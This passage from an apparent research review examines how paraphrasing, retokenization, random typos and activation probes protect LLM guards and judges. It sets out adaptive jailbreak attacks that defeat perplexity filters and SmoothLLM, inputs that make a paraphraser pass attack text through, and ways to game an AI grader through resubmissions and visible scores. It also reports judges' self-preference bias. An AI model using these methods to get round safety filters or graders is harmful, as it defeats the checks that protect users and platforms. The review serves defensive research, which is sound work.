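| 50,000 | 60% | 30,000 | about 37,700 |

The vote can therefore remove nearly all of the errors, remove none of them, or even add some, and an operator can't predict which from the 3% average. Pinneri and Louizos found changed labels at least 30 times as often among borderline answers as among confidently safe ones, which rules out an equal risk for every message. Their results don't show which of the other cases is closest, because they counted the answers for which at least one paraphrase changed the label, not the share of paraphrases that changed it. To find out, an operator would have to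 alter each honest message many times and record a separate rate for each message.

Even when voting can't correct the verdicts, it can identify the messages at risk. If 60,000 messages each have a 50% chance of being wrongly blocked per copy, the verdicts on the eleven copies will differ for practically all of them and match for all other messages. The operator could send those 60,000 to a slower, more careful check, though that is twice as many messages as the guard would have wrongly blocked.

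### Training guards on altered text

Pinneri and Louizos also tried to make the guards less sensitive to wording. They gave each guard an answer and its paraphrases, calculated one target score for the whole set, and trained the guard to give every version that score. The training requires no human labels.

The choice of target matters a good deal. Using the mean score made the guards very consistent, but partly because it pushed everything toward "safe". Accuracy on a separate set of human-labeled answers fell. Pinneri and Louizos did better with a more cautious target. If a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest, they used the 25th percentile of the scores, so those few could not raise the target for the whole set. If a few looked much less safe, they used the 75th percentile, and otherwise roughly the 40th.

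With this target, the average rate of changed labels fell by about 58%, and accuracy improved slightly for five of the six guards. The average weights the confidently safe, borderline and confidently unsafe groups equally, but most honest traffic is probably confidently safe. In that group, training didn't reliably carry over to the odd styles. The rate fell for three guards but rose for the other three, including from 6.5% to 10.0% for the larger Llama Guard and from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite Guardian.

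In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Llama Guard to withstand attacks that add, replace or reword text. They left the original model unchanged and added small trainable layers, using only 300 clean and 300 attacked dialogues. Across twelve attacks and three datasets, the accuracy of Llama Guard 3 rose from 0–35% to 66–100%.

After training, the guard's accuracy on clean text fell from 100% to 92% on all three datasets. The perfect score before training suggests that Lv and colleagues used the guard's own verdicts as the correct answers. If so, training changed 8% of those verdicts, some of which may have been wrong to begin with. At that rate, a million inputs would produce 80,000 changed verdicts, considerably more than in the example above. A vote over altered copies would not reverse these changes, because the guard itself has changed.

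### Typos and probes

Some systems use a probe instead of a separate guard model. A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations to decide whether a message is malicious. Activations are the internal numbers the model computes for every token as it reads the message. The model has to compute them anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious messages, using data from 29 public datasets. The probe used only the activations at the last token of the user's message. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless messages, it caught 97.4% of malicious ones. After the researchers added ordinary typing slips, changing about 3.3 characters per message, it caught only 85.4%, so the share it missed rose more than fivefold. They call this a stress test because few people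 make all of these slips together.

The position of the typos explains much of the loss. On average, a typo rotated the activation vector at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees, but less than 15% of that effect remained ten tokens later. Most of the typos were near the end of the message, where the probe read the activations.

David and colleagues then compared probes that use different parts of the message. The table shows how many percentage points each probe's detection rate fell when typos were concentrated near the end of the message and when every second word had a typo.

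| Activations the probe uses | Slips near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, plain average | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, weighted by learned importance | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, strongest signals only | 0.5 | 3.9 |

The scattered typos are more relevant to preprocessing. One typo per two words changes roughly 9% of the characters in English text, close to the 10% in many SmoothLLM tests, although SmoothLLM's random characters are harder to read than neighboring-key typos. A probe that averages over every token handles typos near the end almost perfectly, but it would be a poor choice behind a defense that scatters typos throughout the message.

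The typos also affected the chat models. Another model compared their replies to the clean and altered prompts, and rated the request as interpreted the same way in 94.6% of pairs but the replies as equivalent in only 76.6%. For malicious prompts, the reply changed between refusing and complying in 9.2% of pairs, slightly more often toward complying. That fits the earlier finding that unusual tokens weaken refusals.

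Training the last-token probe on messages with random typos raised its detection rate on altered text from 85.4% to 93.8%, recovering about 70% of the loss, while detection on clean text stayed at about 97.5%. Adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message worked better. The system took the probe's reading at the end of this text, where the effect of the typos had largely faded, and removed the text before the model replied. A probe trained this way caught 99.3% of malicious messages on clean text and 98.7% on altered text, and added almost no delay for a single request.

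All of these rates are for messages from the datasets the probe was trained on. When David and colleagues tested the probe on a whole dataset held out from training, its accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%, before they added any typos. If an operator's users write differently from the training data, the probe could therefore lose more accuracy from that difference than from typos.

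### Rewording to hide who wrote an answer

Judges' sensitivity to wording can also be useful. AI judges tend to favor answers they wrote themselves, a bias called self-preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to reduce this bias by making a judge's own answers harder for it to recognize.

They used multiple-choice questions about long texts, so they knew which answers were correct. A judge chose between its own answer and another model's, each with a short explanation. Before the comparison, a third model replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. The table shows how often four judges chose the correct answer when their own was wrong, and how the synonyms affected their accuracy over all questions.

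| Judge | Own answer wrong, before | Own answer wrong, after | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | −0.26 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | +2.34 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | +2.33 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | +0.05 |

All four became better at rejecting their own mistakes. Mistral-Small improved most, but its overall accuracy fell slightly, so it must also have rejected more of its own correct answers. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges that Mahbub and Feng tested, and the changes ranged from a gain of 5.35 for Llama-3.1-8B to a loss of 2.80 for DeepSeek-V3.

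The synonyms don't seem to have worked by making the explanations worse. Mahbub and Feng had people compare 500 explanations before and after the change, and the reviewers saw no difference in quality. The same replacements also had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer.

Heavier rewording had the opposite effect. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judges then recognized their own answers more often and favored their own wrong answers more, even though the paraphrasing should have removed the clues to authorship. Mahbub and Feng conclude that, with no difference in style, the judges picked the answer they agreed with. Paraphrasing can't prevent this without changing what the answer says.

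Mahbub and Feng also tested the idea on programs, which another model rewrote in a different coding style. They discarded the rewritten programs that no longer produced the same output, about 2% of the total. A grading platform could filter out faulty rewrites this way only if it had tests to run on every submission.

It is also unclear how much self-preference there was to remove. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, note that a judge that got a question wrong is likely to misjudge other answers to it too. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and counted only the extra preference for the judge's own. On the same reading questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of winning, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave another model's wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B preferred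 other models' wrong answers to their own.

By this measure, hiding who wrote an answer could correct only a small part of Llama 4 Scout's mistakes and none of the two smaller judges' mistakes. Mahbub and Feng also recommend the simpler remedy of not letting a model judge its own answers, which removes direct self-preference without changing any text.

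## Attackers who know the defense is there

Nearly all the attacks described so far were static. Preparing an attack with the defense in mind can make a very large difference.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked Llama-3-8B behind a perplexity filter. An attack prepared against the model alone, as in a static test, succeeded on 8.0% of harmful requests. An attack prepared against the model and filter together succeeded on 88.0% with the same search budget, and on 99.3% with a search up to five times as long.

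### Why these defenses can fail

A defense that preserves the meaning of legitimate text also preserves manipulation that depends on meaning. An attacker who knows about the defense can therefore try ordinary persuasive language instead of unreadable strings.

A paraphraser is also a language model that reads the attacker's text, and Hase and colleagues point out that an operator who adds one may have to defend it too. On a grading platform, the attack might succeed without reaching the judge. If the submission gets the paraphraser to correct the kinetic energy formula and the final speed, the judge receives a correct answer and gives it 10 out of 10. In semantic smoothing, the protected model does the rewriting itself, so text that can influence it may affect both steps. BPE-dropout and random typos avoid this problem because simple programs produce them.

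An attacker can defeat random changes without predicting which characters will change, because an attack that survives most alterations will usually win the vote.

### Getting attack text through a paraphraser

Jain and colleagues tested whether an attacker with white-box access could defeat their paraphrase defense. They used Llama-2-7B-chat as the paraphraser, whose parameters are public, unlike those of GPT-3.5. An automated search found an unreadable input that made the model return a ten-token attack string exactly, even though it was told to paraphrase.

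This example shows that a paraphraser can fail in this way, but not how often it does. Jain and colleagues describe only one string, half as long as the suffixes in their main experiments. They give no success rate for the complete system, in which the harmful request would also have to get through. They expect the attack to be harder when the paraphraser and its instructions are secret, but leave that case to future work. They also didn't test readable text that influences the paraphraser, which an attacker could write without an automated search.

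### An adapted attack on retokenization

To test retokenization, Jain and colleagues prepared an attack string that BPE-dropout could hardly split further. The table compares its success rate with that of the original suffixes.

| Model | Dropout rate | No suffix | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
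| Guanaco-7B | 0 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Falcon-7B | 0 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The paper concludes that the adapted attack does no better than the original against the defense. This is true for Vicuna, where the adapted attack scored 0.11 and the original 0.52, and for Guanaco (0.50 and 0.52), but the adapted attack did slightly better on Falcon.

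The Vicuna result is hardly evidence for retokenization because the adapted string had almost no effect on Vicuna even with normal tokens. The result is more informative for Guanaco, where the string did work without the defense. Retokenization removed 59% of the string's effect there, compared with 67% for the original suffixes, but the adapted string was weaker to begin with.

Jain and colleagues prepared the string without BPE-dropout running, so their test doesn't show what a search would find if it had to handle random splits from the start. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters. In their attack on the perplexity filter, a mismatch between the tokens used in the search and those used in the test cut the success rate from 88.0% to 9.3%. This supports the idea that strings found by search depend on exact tokens, and it means that a search run without the unusual splits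 is a weak test of a defense that relies on them.

### The stand-in for SmoothLLM

The suffix search GCG uses gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the model's output. GCG cannot calculate gradients through SmoothLLM because the defense changes characters at random and takes a vote. Robey and colleagues therefore prepared suffixes against an approximation of SmoothLLM that changes tokens at random, then tried them on the real defense with ten copies of each prompt. These suffixes were no stronger than ones prepared against an undefended model. Robey's later thesis repeats this result.

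SmoothLLM changes characters, which can split a word into more tokens, whereas the stand-in changes whole tokens and keeps their number the same. The suffixes may therefore have failed because they suited the stand-in and not SmoothLLM. The test also covers only suffixes from one kind of search, not readable attacks, which already got past SmoothLLM much more often in static tests.

Robey and colleagues also prove that GCG can't be applied directly to SmoothLLM because the defense has no usable gradients. However, an attacker can use a search that doesn't need gradients. Chen and colleagues found that their search against the perplexity filter worked better without gradients.

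### Later tests by other researchers

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* tested both smoothing defenses against an adaptive version of PAIR. The paper introduces a rival defense, which adds typos to each copy and then rewrites it. The table shows the success rates of static and adaptive PAIR. Semantic smoothing used its policy network.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM, static | SmoothLLM, adaptive | Semantic smoothing, static | Semantic smoothing, adaptive |
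|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 98% | 52% | 60% | 22% | 28% |
| Llama-2-7B | 12% | 6% | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 24% | 28% | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 34% | 40% | 24% | 22% |

Adapting the attack added at most eight percentage points. Every figure is an even number, which suggests 50 requests, so eight points would be four requests. The gain may be small because PAIR's static prompts are already readable and don't depend much on exact characters. The paper's own defense did a little better than semantic smoothing, with adaptive rates between 2% and 22%.

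The researchers used only PAIR because they assume that a white-box attack needs gradients from the defense. Chen and colleagues didn't make that assumption, and their attack had much more success against SmoothLLM. With the defense on, it succeeded on 38% of 50 requests for Vicuna-7B, 32% for Llama-2-7B and 36% for Llama-3-8B. In the SmoothLLM paper's tests, suffix attacks succeeded about 1% of the time or less at the better settings. Chen and colleagues counted any reply without refusal wording as a success, so some of the successes may be confused replies to garbled prompts.

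In the same test, SmoothLLM still looks far better than the four defenses that make no random changes: a perplexity filter and three that add instructions or examples to the prompt. With these four defenses, the models refused between 0% and 2% of the attacked requests. The test did not include paraphrasing or retokenization.

Chen and colleagues warn against crediting SmoothLLM with the full 62% to 68%. Its randomness makes the result of each attempt noisy, so a search can miss attacks that exist. They expect the true robustness to be low, because a 20-token suffix is long enough to change what a request appears to ask for.

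They therefore also calculated how much protection random changes can guarantee for safety detectors, which do the same job as guard models. When GPT-4o was the detector and a program randomly replaced tokens in the request before it read them, its verdict was provably safe from changes to about two tokens on average. For a Llama-3-8B detector facing only suffix attacks, the average was 6.41 tokens, still far fewer than the 20 that the attacker used. The guarantee also applies to replacing random tokens, whereas SmoothLLM changes random characters.

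*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent evaluation. It tested twelve recent defenses with attacks adapted to each, and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time. None of the twelve was a paraphrase defense, retokenization or random perturbation, so the paper doesn't provide an attack success rate for any defense covered here. Its results are still a good reason to distrust tests that use only fixed attacks.

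### Secrecy, cost and the lesson from images

Jain and colleagues argue that a defense can be useful even if an attacker with full knowledge could defeat it, since few attackers have that knowledge. They note that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID also owe much of their security to secrecy. They add that an attacker who has a chat model's parameters can retrain the model to stop refusing, so they don't need a clever prompt.

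They also argue that text attacks take far more computation than image attacks. An image attack can succeed after a single gradient calculation, while the text attack in their experiments used 513,000 model evaluations spread over two models, a difference they put at five to six orders of magnitude. A defense that makes the search even harder might make the attack impractical, so they propose limiting how much computation an attacker may use in tests, much as image researchers limit how far an attacker may change the pixels.

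The opposing view comes from experience with image classifiers. Researchers proposed many preprocessing steps to remove malicious changes from an image before classification. Jain and colleagues recount that these steps often only stalled the attacker's search, a problem that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018. Attackers who adapted their search to the defense could get past it, as Tramer and colleagues did in 2020. Keeping a defense secret wasn't reliable either, since Carlini and Wagner had defeated detectors of manipulated images in 2017 without access to the detectors' parameters. A preprocessing defense by Nie and colleagues was still unbroken in 2023, but two analyses suggested that this was only because attacking it took too much computation.

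Nasr and colleagues reject limits on how much computation an attacker can use. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as in cryptography. But they don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of GPUs can defeat it in 24 hours.

Running 513,000 evaluations would take roughly three hours on one A100 graphics processor, given that Robey and colleagues used 256,000 queries to produce a suffix in about 90 minutes. That is manageable for an attacker with a copy of the model, but no platform would accept half a million submissions from one student. Whether the number of evaluations deters an attacker therefore depends on whether they can search on their own computer and then transfer the result. Jain and colleagues list this as an open question.

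They also wrote that text searches, though weak, might improve rapidly, and searches against one defense did. In 2023 they tried to produce suffixes that would pass a perplexity filter, but the attack stopped working as they made the text more probable. They saw this as a sharp contrast with images. Two years later, Chen and colleagues defeated a perplexity filter almost every time. This weakens the argument that searching over text is too difficult for the lesson from images to apply, though it doesn't prove that paraphrasing will also be defeated.

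Chen and colleagues don't dismiss the defenses they broke, because most real attackers know less than theirs did. A reasonable reading is that a white-box test shows what a defense can't guarantee, while a gray-box test estimates what it might stop for now. An operator can't learn either of these from static results alone.

### What changes when the target is a judge

White-box attacks are a realistic concern whenever a platform uses a judge with public parameters. They may seem pointless against an open chat model, because an attacker can retrain the model and use that copy instead. That argument doesn't apply to judges. A student can retrain a copy of an open judge, but the grade still comes from the platform's copy, which the student has to attack through the submission.

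Repeated submissions weaken defenses that rely on chance. If an attack gets through with probability s on each submission, and the platform makes fresh random changes each time, the chance that it gets through at least once in r submissions is

1 − (1 − s)ʳ.

An attack that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 submissions. If the platform keeps the best grade, one success is enough. Honest students also gain from this rule, because they can resubmit the same essay until they get a lucky score. Grading only the first submission, or averaging all of them, removes most of the advantage. Reusing the same random changes for identical text would also help, but a student could get around this by editing a word.

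An attacker learns more from a visible score than from a chat model's refusal. A refusal shows only that the attempt failed, while a score that rises from 5 to 6 shows that the last change helped. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors with an automated attack that could use each detector's confidence score. It got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Hiding the scores would make such a search harder, but it wouldn't stop human attackers. In the same study's attack competition, more than 500 participants together succeeded in every scenario, even with limited feedback.

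Random alterations also slow an attacker down by making the scores noisier. Suppose repeated scores of the same text have a standard deviation of one point, and the attacker wants to know whether a new wording raises the score by half a point. The attacker would need about 63 submissions of each wording, by the usual statistical standards of a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the platform averages the scores of ten altered copies, the standard deviation falls to about 0.32 and seven submissions of each are enough. Averaging makes honest grades more reliable, but it also helps attackers measure their progress. A limit of two or three submissions would protect better than noise, without making grades less accurate.

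Keeping the preprocessing step secret probably helps, but perhaps not much. Nasr and colleagues tested this with MELON, a defense for AI agents that runs the model a second time with a hidden prompt. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% with full knowledge. MELON works differently from paraphrasing or random typos, so secrecy may make a larger or smaller difference for those defenses. The result is still a useful warning that an attack can succeed by chance against a defense the attacker doesn't know about.

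A grading platform that shows students the judge's comments would also have trouble keeping its defense secret. Comments about typos in a clean essay would reveal that something had changed the characters, and a quotation of a sentence the student never wrote would reveal that the essay had been paraphrased. The platform could withhold the comments, but honest students would then have no explanation for their grade and no way to notice that the judge had graded a damaged copy.
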